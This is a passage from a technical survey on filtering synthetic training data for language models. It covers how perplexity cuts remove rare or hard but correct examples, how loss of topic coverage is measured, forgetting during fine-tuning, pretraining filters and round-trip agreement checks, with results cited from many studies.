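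The filter can also remove the examples from which the target model would learn most. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. In training, the gradient that raises the raw score of the token in the text is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient is therefore 19 times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95. A wrong token with p = 0.05 gets the same large gradient as a correct one, so the examples with the highest perplexity include both the most instructive and the most damaging.

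This reasoning assumes that the scoring model and the target model have learned similar things. A filter that uses a scoring model with 500 million parameters may remove a fact that a target model with 70 billion parameters already learned in pretraining, in which case the removal does little harm.

The same mixture occurs in formal proofs. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) trains a model to write formal proofs one step at a time and rejects the steps at both ends of the perplexity range. It describes the high-perplexity steps as often noisy or "unnecessarily complex". A complex step in a valid proof is still correct, so the filter removes correct steps along with noisy ones.

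However, hard examples are not always worth keeping. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that hard examples in preference data lowered the trained model's performance. To test whether wrong labels were the cause, the researchers flipped the labels of the 40 percent of examples with the highest validation loss. Performance still dropped, so most of these examples probably had correct labels and were harmful anyway.

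Evidence from synthetic data also points weakly against keeping the hardest examples. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, trained a classifier on examples written by people and by several language models. During training, they recorded how often it predicted each example's label correctly and how much probability it gave that label. They then trained new classifiers on selected thirds of each set. On the synthetic sets, the examples the classifier got right most often generally made better training data than the hardest ones. One likely reason is that the hardest synthetic examples include more of the generator's mistakes.

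For film reviews written by Gemma 3 12B, training on the third that the classifier got right most often gave 42.4 percent accuracy, and one way of choosing the hardest third gave 42.0, compared with 38.7 for a random third. Some subsets from other generators trained classifiers that scored 17.6 percent, no better than guessing among the five possible ratings. For film reviews written by people, the hardest third gave at most 33.2 percent, compared with 54.2 for a random third, so training only on hard examples can also reduce accuracy when the text is not synthetic.

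The evidence that perplexity filters remove useful data is better for web text. In the Dolma experiment in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, described earlier, perplexity filtering raised the average score but lowered the score on arithmetic, logic and similar problems. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of code and mathematics, which are a small part of the corpus (code is 13.4 percent). They did not count how much code the filter removed, but their explanation fits the loss of code that Ankner and colleagues found when they filtered the Pile.

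### High perplexity as a sign of diversity

Studies of synthetic data also use perplexity to measure diversity, and they treat a high value as desirable. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which examines how the diversity of synthetic data affects fine-tuning, reports both perplexity and lexical diversity. Two Llama models gave their own output median perplexities of 1.32 and 1.21. They gave human-written text, which also had more diverse wording, 7.04 and 5.44. If a training set mixes the two kinds of text and the target model scores them, a filter that rejects high-perplexity examples will remove human-written ones first.

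Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, discard the most predictable output. They ask the generator to estimate, for each idea it proposes, the probability that another language model would propose the same one, and they reject ideas at 0.10 or above. For example, they reject a smart water bottle (0.45) and keep a shipping container with walls of compressed farm waste (0.03). The method also rejects near-duplicates and rewrites the prompt for each batch.

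The full method produced no near-duplicates between the first and last 50 of 200 batches, whereas plain prompting averaged 5.6 percent. The estimate concerns the idea, not the wording, so an unusual idea in plain prose can pass both this test and a perplexity filter. An unusual idea that requires unusual words is likely to pass this test but fail the filter.

Perplexity is a poor measure of diversity. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write textbook-style passages on either 100,000 or 300,000 topics, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic. The perplexity of the passages under GPT-2 Large hardly differed between these sets. This makes sense because a thousand predictable passages, each on a different subject, are varied as a set even though each one has low perplexity.

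To compute their own measure, they repeatedly draw ten passages at random, ask a language model to sort them into groups, and divide the number of groups by the number of passages per group. Five groups of two give 2.5, and two groups of five give 0.4. The average over 5,000 draws was generally higher for the sets with more topics. Models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters performed better on average when trained on sets with higher scores.

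A rise in a dataset's average perplexity can therefore mean more variety, more noise or both. Measuring the mix of topics directly is a better way to find out how filtering has changed variety.

### How a cut changes the mix of topics

Suppose 200 of the 800 correct pairs in the invented set are on rare topics and the other 600 are on common ones. Of the 190 correct pairs that the 30 percent cut rejects, 150 are on rare topics.

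| Correct pairs | Rare topics | Common topics | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| Rejected | 150 | 40 | 79% |
| Kept | 50 | 560 | 8% |

The filter rejects 24 percent of the correct pairs overall, but 75 percent of those on rare topics and 7 percent of those on common ones. The looser cut at 10 percent removes only 30 correct pairs. Even if all of them were on rare topics, the share of remaining correct pairs on rare topics would fall to no less than 22 percent.

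The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) expresses this loss of coverage as one number. Let P be the share of each topic before the cut, Q its share afterwards, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = sum over topics of P × log₂(P / M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in Zhang and Gross's formula. JSD is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 bit when they have no topic in common. The comparison with M keeps it finite even if a topic disappears from the kept set, whereas KL(P, Q) would become infinite.

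In the example, P is 25 percent rare and 75 percent common, Q is 8.2 percent rare and 91.8 percent common, and their average, M, is 16.6 percent rare and 83.4 percent common. KL(P, M) is 0.033 bits and KL(Q, M) is 0.044 bits, so their mean, the JSD, is about 0.04 bits.

That value is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but removing 190 correct pairs at random would give a JSD of only about 0.0001. The random value grows with the number of topics, to about 0.003 with 50 topics, because the share of each small topic fluctuates more. A JSD is therefore hard to interpret without the value for a random selection of the same size.

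The choice of reference set also affects the result. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) found that its measure of diversity in synthetic maths problems correlated with the performance of models trained on them. It used a synthetic reference generated from the full GSM8K training set, because comparing against the human-written GSM8K problems would have mixed differences in writing style with differences in the problems themselves. For a filter, the natural reference is the synthetic set before filtering. If noise is concentrated in one topic, a good filter will lower that topic's share, so the comparison should use only correct examples where correctness labels are available.

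### Difficulty against random selection

*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning works better on the hardest examples. For each of five scores, it kept the examples ranked most difficult.

| Score | What it measures | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How poorly the model predicts the text | Highest |
| Confidence | Average probability of the correct output during training | Lowest |
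| Variability | How much that probability changes between passes through the data | Highest |
| Variance of gradients | How much the influence of the input words on the output changes during training | Highest |
| Pointwise usable information | How much the input helps to predict the output | Lowest |

Perplexity requires one pass over the data. The other scores require fine-tuning on the full dataset first, and pointwise usable information requires fine-tuning twice, once with the inputs removed. Like the IFD score, pointwise usable information compares predictions of the output with and without the input.

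The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. They chose sets on which fine-tuning helps a great deal. On CosmosQA, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 60.6 to 85.3 percent. For each score, they trained on the hardest 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the examples and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size.

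Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. Among the difficulty scores, variability did best on Social IQa and variance of gradients did best on the other two sets. With most methods, including random selection, training on half of the data nearly matched training on all of it, so these sets contain a lot of redundancy.

Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples covered too little of the dataset. To measure coverage, they took the target model's internal representation of every example at the last token, before fine-tuning, and grouped similar representations into clusters with k-means. They then computed the JSD between the clusters' shares in the full dataset and in each selection, and averaged it over many numbers of clusters and ten random starts. Random selection had the lowest JSD for every dataset, model and percentage.

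Models trained on selections with a higher JSD, and so a greater loss of coverage, were less accurate. The rank correlation between JSD and accuracy ranged from −0.71, for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, to −0.90, for OLMo 2 7B on Social IQa. These figures overstate the case for coverage because they pool selections of every size. The small size of a 1 percent selection partly explains both its high JSD and the low accuracy of the model trained on it, so some correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect of its own. The researchers leave open whether losing coverage causes the lower accuracy.

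Their next experiment is better evidence. They divided the data into as many clusters as there were examples to keep and drew one example at random from each. This matched plain random selection and occasionally beat it, and accuracy rose more steadily as they kept more examples. Taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead gave no gain and lowered accuracy for some of the smallest selections. Both versions covered the same clusters, so choosing by perplexity added nothing.

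Each multiple-choice set covers one kind of task, so a random sample represents it well. Pandia and colleagues also used 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a training mixture that spans many domains. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on this data and tested the model on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning (BBH) and Python programming (HumanEval). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Selection | MMLU, 1% | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
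|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| All the data | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Selecting the 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave very poor results on reasoning and programming. With 25 percent of the data, selection by perplexity had caught up with random selection on reasoning but was still six points behind it on programming. Cluster selection's lead over random selection is less certain. On HumanEval, random selection scored 36.5, 31.1 and 36.4 with 5, 10 and 15 percent of the data, so a gap of two or three points could be chance.

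Pandia and colleagues kept the highest-perplexity examples, which a noise filter removes. Their experiments therefore don't show whether cutting the high end or the low end helps. They are relevant to either kind of cut only for what they show about coverage. A cut anywhere in the ranking can leave fewer examples of some kinds, and the selections that reduced coverage most tended to produce weaker models.

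### Auditing the rejected examples

An audit estimates how many correct examples a filter removes and whether removing them affects the target model. It requires the rejected examples, a few hours of reading and at least two training runs.

1. Give every example a topic. The topic named in the generator's prompt is the best source. If the prompts did not name one, cluster the examples as Pandia and colleagues did and read a few from each cluster to check that the groups make sense. Chen and colleagues found that k-means rated a set with 300,000 topics as less diverse than one with 100,000, so a cluster count alone is not a safe measure.

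2. Read a random sample of about 100 rejected examples, without seeing their scores, and mark each as garbled, wrong or correct. Look up unfamiliar facts, because a reader who has never heard of Ngerulmud may mark it wrong for the same reason that the scoring model gave it a low probability. For each correct example, note whether it is hard, rare in topic or style, or about an obscure fact. In the invented set, 190 of the 300 rejected pairs are correct, so a sample of 100 would contain about 63 of them, give or take 8.

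3. Compare topic shares before and after the cut. Compute the rejection rate of each topic and the JSD, along with the JSD of several random selections of the same size. A topic that loses three quarters of its examples while others lose a tenth is the first place to look.

4. Cut within each topic instead of across the whole set. Suppose noise is equally common everywhere, so that the 1,000 pairs include 250 on rare topics and 750 on common ones. A 30 percent cut within each group removes 75 pairs on rare topics. Even if all 75 were correct, 125 correct pairs on rare topics would remain instead of 50.

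5. Train the target model once with the rejected correct examples restored. To keep the size of the training set fixed, remove an equal number of kept examples at random. If reading every rejected example would take too long, restore the topics in which nearly all the sampled rejections were correct. Then compare accuracy with that of the model trained on the filtered set, and repeat both runs with other random seeds if the difference is small.

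The last step can miss damage if the test set contains few questions on the affected topics. If rare topics make up 5 percent of the test questions, a 10-point drop in accuracy on them lowers the average by only half a point. Accuracy on those topics should therefore be reported separately, with enough questions to measure it.

Cutting the same share from every topic works badly if some topics have more noise than others. Generators probably make more mistakes on rare topics, where they know less, so rare topics may need a stricter cut. The labels from step 2, together with labels for a similar sample of kept examples, show how much noise each topic contains. Topics with only a few dozen examples should be merged before cutting, since a percentile cut on so few scores depends mostly on chance.

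Another remedy is to add more of the rare material to the data the filter is built from. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* tried this with its own token-frequency filter. When the researchers added an equal amount of GitHub code to the text used to compute the frequencies, the score on arithmetic, logic and similar problems rose from 11.13 to 12.22, and the average rose from 9.20 to 9.48. The equivalent for a perplexity filter is to add text on the rare topics to the scoring model's training data. That would not help if the added text contained the generator's own mistakes.

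The same researchers tested how sensitive their frequency filter was to rare terms, and their method would also work for a perplexity filter. They took 1,000 ordinary blocks of 512 tokens and inserted invented words such as "prosecromeda", each made from two rare tokens. With seven insertions, 98 percent of the blocks still passed the filter, and with nine, 67 percent did. For comparison, the title of a Wikipedia article appears about once per block of its text. Running this test on a perplexity filter, with blocks as short as the real examples, would show how many technical terms a correct answer can contain before the filter rejects it.

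### Rewriting rejected examples

A flawed example can sometimes be repaired instead of removed. *GR-SAP* tests both options on synthetic examples that preserve safety training. Fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task, such as maths problems, can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers can prevent this by mixing in some of the original safety data, but they rarely have access to it. *GR-SAP* therefore has the model generate harmful requests, then answer them. These examples make up a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

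A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, computes the perplexity of each request, and the two-sided cut removes the requests with the highest and lowest 5 percent of scores. Further filters remove near-duplicates and off-topic requests. A separate classifier then looks for unsafe responses. In one version of the method, the researchers exclude these examples. In the other, they tell the model that the request is harmful, ask it to refuse, and use the refusal as the new response.

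The table shows the percentage of the fine-tuned models' responses that were unsafe on four safety tests, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks with three runs each. The filters are cumulative, and the last two rows are alternatives.

| Safety data mixed in | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| All generated examples | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| After the perplexity cut | 5.72 | 0.54 |
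| After removing near-duplicates | 6.24 | 0.55 |
| After removing off-topic requests | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| Unsafe responses excluded | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe responses rewritten | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Rewriting worked far better than exclusion for Llama 3, while OLMo 2 gave so few unsafe responses that there was little left to improve. The researchers think the requests that drew unsafe responses lie at the boundary of what the model refuses, so the model learns more from them than from requests it already refuses.

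The comparison probably exaggerates the value of keeping these examples, because it also makes them appear more often. Unsafe responses typically made up less than 10 percent of the generated set, but the method draws rewritten and ordinary examples in equal numbers when it has enough of both. The tests also count only unsafe responses, so they would not show whether a model had begun to refuse legitimate requests. One request that Llama 3 answered was for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider acceptable.

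The table also contains a direct test of the perplexity cut. Every version mixed in the same number of safety examples, so the row for all generated examples serves as a random selection of the same size. Compared with that row, the cut lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 0.19 points for Llama 3 and 0.01 for OLMo 2. For Llama 3, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 0.8 points, and the rate fell on four of the five tasks but rose on the fifth. Accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks changed by less than one point in every case.

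The filter had no detectable effect on safety or accuracy. It removed only a tenth of the requests, so it could do little good or harm. The researchers do not report how many of the rejected requests were sound, so the filter may have removed a few unusual requests that the model needed to learn to refuse.

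## How the training goal and the size of the model change the result

Fine-tuning a model on one task often weakens skills that the task doesn't use, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In an example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on nutrition reduced the share of non-food queries it acknowledged from 99.6 percent to 10.7 percent. Predictable training examples appear to limit this loss, while varied ones appear to prepare a model better for unfamiliar problems. The same filter can therefore appear to help or hurt, depending on what the test measures, the model's size and the length of training.

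### Fine-tuning on model-written answers

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) replaced the human answers in small training sets with answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on each version. The sets included 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 1,000 competition algebra problems and 1,000 common-sense questions. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in percent.

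| Source of the training answers | Trained and tested on GSM8K | Trained and tested on algebra | Trained on algebra, tested on GSM8K | Trained on common sense, tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.3 | 18.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| People | 43.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.6 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 45.7 |

Training on human-written algebra solutions lowered Mistral's GSM8K accuracy by 15 points, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it by 14. Llama 2 usually gained less from the model-written solutions. After algebra training, it scored 36.0 percent on GSM8K with human solutions, 35.0 percent with GPT-4's and 31.7 percent with Claude's.

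The model-written answers had much lower perplexity than the human ones under both target models. They were also more detailed, but the added detail probably doesn't explain the gains, because Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2 to 23.9 percent when GPT-4 wrote longer, step-by-step algebra solutions.

To isolate the effect of perplexity, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into a low-perplexity and a high-perplexity set. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3 percent after training on GPT-4 answers with an average perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1 percent after training on versions with an average of 4.66. Training on the low-perplexity set gave higher scores in all 12 comparisons across two generators, two target models and three tasks, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence for using perplexity to choose among several answers to the same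 question, but weaker evidence for rejecting questions whose answers are all hard to predict, because both sets included every question.

In another test, Mistral answered the common-sense questions itself, and the researchers kept the answers that passed an automatic check. Training on these answers gave 58.6 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for training on human answers. Many of the kept answers had reached the right choice through unsound reasoning, and their predictable wording did not make up for it.

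### What predictable text does to other skills

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured the loss of other skills directly. They fine-tuned models on the Python problems in MBPP and tested them on Python, competition maths, GSM8K, science questions and database queries. They compared four kinds of training answer:

- The original human answers.
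- Answers by the target model itself. It wrote 32 per problem, and the researchers kept correct ones with low perplexity.
- The human answers as rephrased by the target model.
- The human answers with improbable tokens masked. The model still read these tokens as context, but training did not push it to predict them.

The mask covered tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), a little over a fifth of all tokens. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before fine-tuning, with the other tasks averaged.

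| Training answers | Llama 3 8B, Python | Llama 3 8B, other tasks | Gemma 2 2B, Python | Gemma 2 2B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −2.2 | −34.7 | −21.8 | −38.2 |
| Target model's own | +1.6 | +3.1 | +5.7 | −8.1 |
| Human, rephrased | −9.6 | −5.3 | −4.7 | −3.2 |
| Human, improbable tokens masked | +3.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Measured with Llama 3, the average perplexity was 4.83 for the human answers, 1.69 for the rephrased ones and 1.16 for the model's own. Training on the human answers cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 72.6 to 18.5 percent.

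But these figures probably exaggerate the harm. Fine-tuning on human answers also made both models worse at Python, which suggests that the training was too aggressive. When the researchers cut Llama 3's learning rate by a factor of 200, the decline on other tasks shrank to 1.6 percent and Python accuracy rose by 1.3 percent. Masking still did better, with gains of 1.4 and 2.2 percent respectively, but most of the original gap disappeared. A lower learning rate is therefore worth trying before a stricter filter.

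The proposed explanation is that predictable text changes the model's weights less because probable tokens produce small gradients. For Llama 3, the size of the total weight change was 17.75 with human answers, 6.53 with the model's own answers and 0.55 with masking.

The size of the weight change can't fully explain the drop in performance on other tasks. Training Gemma on rephrased answers changed its weights about as much as training it on human answers (5.78 against 5.69), but performance on other tasks fell by 3 percent instead of 38. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on human answers with strong regularisation, which discourages large weight changes. Its weights then changed about as little as with masking (0.54), but its performance on other tasks still fell by 11 percent.

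*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation, attributing most forgetting to tokens that contradict a confident prediction. Suppose two training tokens each have a probability of 0.05, and therefore a perplexity of 20. For the first token, the model gives the other 0.95 to a single alternative. For the second, it spreads the 0.95 evenly over 19 alternatives. Learning the first token means overturning a strong prediction, while learning the second only means favoring one of 20 equally likely options. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, is 0.2 in the first case and 3.0 in the second.

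Their method multiplies the loss on each token by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first token gets a weight of about 0.07 and the second a weight of 1. They fine-tuned models on 19,000 correct maths solutions written by a larger model. For Qwen2.5 32B, the average maths score rose from 43.8 to 66.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 65.5 with the weighting. The average on three general tests fell from 84.8 to 81.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 83.7 with the weighting.

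A perplexity filter treats the two tokens in the example identically, although entropy can be computed in the same forward pass. However, the weighting would slow down correction when the target model is confidently wrong about a fact, because the correct answer also contradicts a confident prediction.

Training on low-perplexity answers preserved other skills even when the answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own Python answers and varied the share that passed the tests. Python accuracy was 59.3 percent before training. After training, it was 60.6 percent when all the answers were correct, 59.3 when three quarters were, and 56.1 when none were. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 77.0 and 77.8 percent in all three cases. Stable scores on other tasks are therefore not evidence that a filter has removed the errors.

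### The case for variety

Variety matters more when the model must solve problems unlike those it trained on. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a generator write 300,000 maths problems modelled on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, tried each problem 16 times. The researchers discarded problems it solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time, which left about 150,000.

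They defined a problem's quality as one minus its solve rate, so "quality" here means difficulty. They measured diversity by counting the distinct skills, such as factoring polynomials, that a set of problems required. They then drew training sets that favoured difficulty, diversity, both or neither, matched in size at between 4,096 and 32,768 problems, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on each.

On MATH, selecting for difficulty helped more than selecting for diversity. At the largest training size, a set with an average quality of 0.8 beat one with 0.2 by more than 2.5 points. On AIME, a harder competition, diversity helped more. With 96 attempts per problem, the model solved 25 percent of the problems after training on the diverse set and 19 percent after training on a random one. This advantage appeared only with about 16 or more attempts. Each AIME exam has just 15 problems, so the six-point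 gap may be only a few problems, but the ranking was similar at other training sizes. Selecting for both difficulty and diversity gave the best results overall. A model trained on about 32,000 examples selected this way scored 45.5 percent on MATH, only 1.5 points below a model trained on 500,000.

Harder problems were also more often invalid. When the researchers checked a sample with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generator's answers were less likely to be right on problems that Gemma solved less often. Selecting hard problems still improved the trained model, probably in part because it trained on Gemma's own successful attempts.

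Using difficulty to guide generation as well caused more trouble. In one version, the generator modelled new problems on the hardest earlier ones for each combination of skills. The resulting set was more varied, but the model trained on it scored 44 percent on MATH, compared with 47 percent for simple generation. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that invalid problems, which look hard, led the generator to write more of them.

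Using several generators is another way to add variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 13,500 general questions. In one version of the training data, a single Llama model answered every question. In the other, Llama and three other models of similar size each answered a quarter of them.

The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had narrowed the models' writing by computing the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' new answers under the original model. A low value means that the answers stayed close to what the original would write. For the 8B model, the average was 1.30 without fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on its own answers, 1.38 after training on answers from four generators and 2.68 after training on human answers. Training on answers from four generators also made both models better at predicting human-written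 answers. For the 70B model, training on answers from one generator of similar size left that ability roughly unchanged.

The study did not test accuracy on other tasks, and mixing generators changes style and safety behaviour as well as variety. Training the 70B model on answers from several generators had a harmful side effect. As the generators got larger, the model more often gave well-written responses to prompts designed to defeat its safety training.

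### Keeping skills and learning new material

These results conflict less than they appear to, because keeping existing skills and learning new material are different goals. Training on a highly predictable answer changes the model little, so it causes little forgetting but can also teach little. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures learning and forgetting separately. It sorts facts by how consistently the model already answers questions about them. After fine-tuning, it tests the model on unknown facts from the training set to measure learning, and on known facts left out of that set to measure forgetting. Training on unknown facts led the model to forget known ones. A filter that rejects answers to which the target model assigns low probability would reduce both learning and forgetting.

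Unpredictable examples are also harder to retain. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) took OLMo 2 7B fine-tuned on Tülu 3 and trained it further on chemistry text. The higher a Tülu 3 example's loss was under the base model, the more the model forgot it. New material may therefore need to be repeated in later training.

One way to serve both goals is to select questions for variety and answers for predictability. The SPARQ problems were new and often hard, but Gemma 2 9B wrote every solution it was trained on, so the solutions were probably predictable to it. SPARQ did not measure their perplexity. The answers can be selected by generating several for each question, checking them, and using conditional perplexity only to choose among the correct ones.

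However, a model can't write correct answers to problems that are too hard for it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3 produced usable answers to only 213 of the 374 Python training problems. The problems it failed on were presumably the harder ones, which a model would need most to improve. For these, an answer from a stronger model is better than none, even if its perplexity is higher.

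### Large models trained on everything

In pretraining, the model has few skills to protect, and the main question is whether bad text wastes training time or does lasting damage. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They compared the whole sample with five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
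|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of 15 million to one billion parameters for different lengths of time, repeating the data when necessary, and measured how well each predicted three held-out collections of text. From about 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five filtered versions with enough training. For the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample had still not beaten the four versions with looser filters after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the sample.

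The amount of training a one-billion-parameter model needed to do better on unfiltered text than on the RefinedWeb version grew quickly with the size of the sample. It needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. The researchers extrapolated to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would give better results at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite.

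They also deliberately added garbage text, including extra web pages with the words in random order. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the sample plus shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which had not caught up after 100 billion. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Strings of invented words contain no such information, but the harm they did also shrank as the models grew.

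Perplexity filters catch garbled text better than other kinds of noise, and these experiments suggest that large models also tolerate it best. Tolerance depends on training length as well as model size. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training*, discussed earlier, 5 percent noise was enough to weaken a one-billion-parameter model.

The findings have limits. The text came from the web before 2023, so it probably contained little model-written material, and none of the five filters used perplexity. Mohri and colleagues also warn that false text resembling good text could still do harm. They illustrate why with a simple model in which a trained system answers a question by a weighted vote of the similar examples in its training data. Let P be the share of the vote for the right answer, and let R be the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right examples that it keeps.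 The filter then lowers the loss on that question by

−log( P + (1 − P) × R )

which is positive only if R is below 1. Suppose 80 of 100 equally similar examples give the right answer. A filter that keeps 72 of these and 10 of the 20 wrong ones raises the right answer's share to 88 percent. If nearly all the examples are right to begin with, filtering can gain almost nothing. The researchers think this is usually the case in Common Crawl. They checked pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and those that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

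Synthetic data can be much worse than that on particular facts. In the earlier example of Palau's capital, nine of ten generated answers were wrong. More training or a larger model would not fix this, because the model would learn the majority answer just as reliably.

Filtering still helps when there is more text than the model can train on. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens, taken from three web datasets either at random or with a filter based on a language model's quality ratings. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks. Every model saw the same number of tokens, so each bad page took the place of a better one. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, by contrast, the model could train on all the good pages and then continue with the bad ones.

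A developer can also label poor text instead of deleting it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) adds a quality label to each example, so the model can learn from poor text and still distinguish it from good text. Models trained on several quality tiers consistently outperformed models trained on the top tier alone, and the gap widened with more compute.

### Choosing a filter for a particular run

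For a small fine-tune that should leave other skills intact, the target model is the best model to score the examples with, and conditional perplexity is most useful for choosing among correct answers to the same question. Rejecting whole questions is riskier because the part of the perplexity range that works best depends on the amount of data kept, as Zhang and Gross found with PPL-Factory. The test set should include tasks outside the training data, since accuracy on the target task alone would not reveal forgetting.

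Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's output to give it new abilities, so a strict perplexity cutoff under the target model works against its purpose. The cutoff would also undo the benefit of using several generators. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, the median perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B was about twice as high for other models' answers as for its own, so a single cutoff would reject mostly the other models' text. Applying a loose cutoff separately to each generator's output avoids this.

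For a large pretraining run, the filter should be looser with more passes over the data. Filtering is worthwhile if the model will see each page at most once and there is text to spare, but a perplexity filter loses much of its value over many passes, when removing garbled pages matters less. Synthetic text in the mixture still needs a separate check for repeated factual errors.

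## Filtering by agreement: round-trip answers, votes and checkers

A fluent wrong answer can have a low perplexity, so a filter needs other evidence to catch it. Agreement filters work out the answer a second time and keep the example only if the two answers match. The second answer can come from another model, from repeated attempts by one model, or from a program. These methods take more computation than scoring a text, but they target errors that barely change a text's perplexity.

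| Check | Extra work for each example | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | One answer from a separate model | A question that does not fit its answer |
| Agreement among several models | One answer from each model | The same, with less dependence on one checker's mistakes |
| Majority vote | Many answers from one model | A slip that the model makes only some of the time |
| Program or test | One run, plus the work of writing the test | A wrong result |
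| Model as judge | One reading of the whole example | Bad steps behind a good result |

### The round-trip check

In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) split the work among three models, each fine-tuned on questions and answers from people.

1. The first model reads a passage and picks a phrase that could answer some question. From a passage about baseball, it picks "1903".
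2. The second model reads the passage and the phrase and writes a question, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. The third model reads the passage and the question, without the phrase, and answers.
4. The filter compares the two answers. Here both are "1903", so it keeps the example.

The researchers ran the procedure on 8 million Wikipedia passages with two sets of models. One set was trained on SQuAD2, whose questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages, and the other on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The check kept 2.4 million examples (30 percent) from the first set and 3.2 million (40 percent) from the second. Question-answering models pretrained on the kept examples did better than models pretrained on unfiltered examples.

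The researchers read a sample of the examples and judged only 39 percent of the 46 kept ones correct, compared with 16 percent of the 44 discarded ones. If these small samples are representative, the check raised the share of correct examples from about 25 percent to 39 percent but also discarded 40 to 50 percent of the correct ones.

The answers can match even when the question is flawed. In the earlier example about contaminated melons, the generator asked whom the CDC had in custody, but the CDC had nobody in custody. A checker that must pick a phrase from the news report would probably also pick the grower, so the example would pass. A checker also trained on unanswerable questions could decline to answer, which might catch some of these cases.

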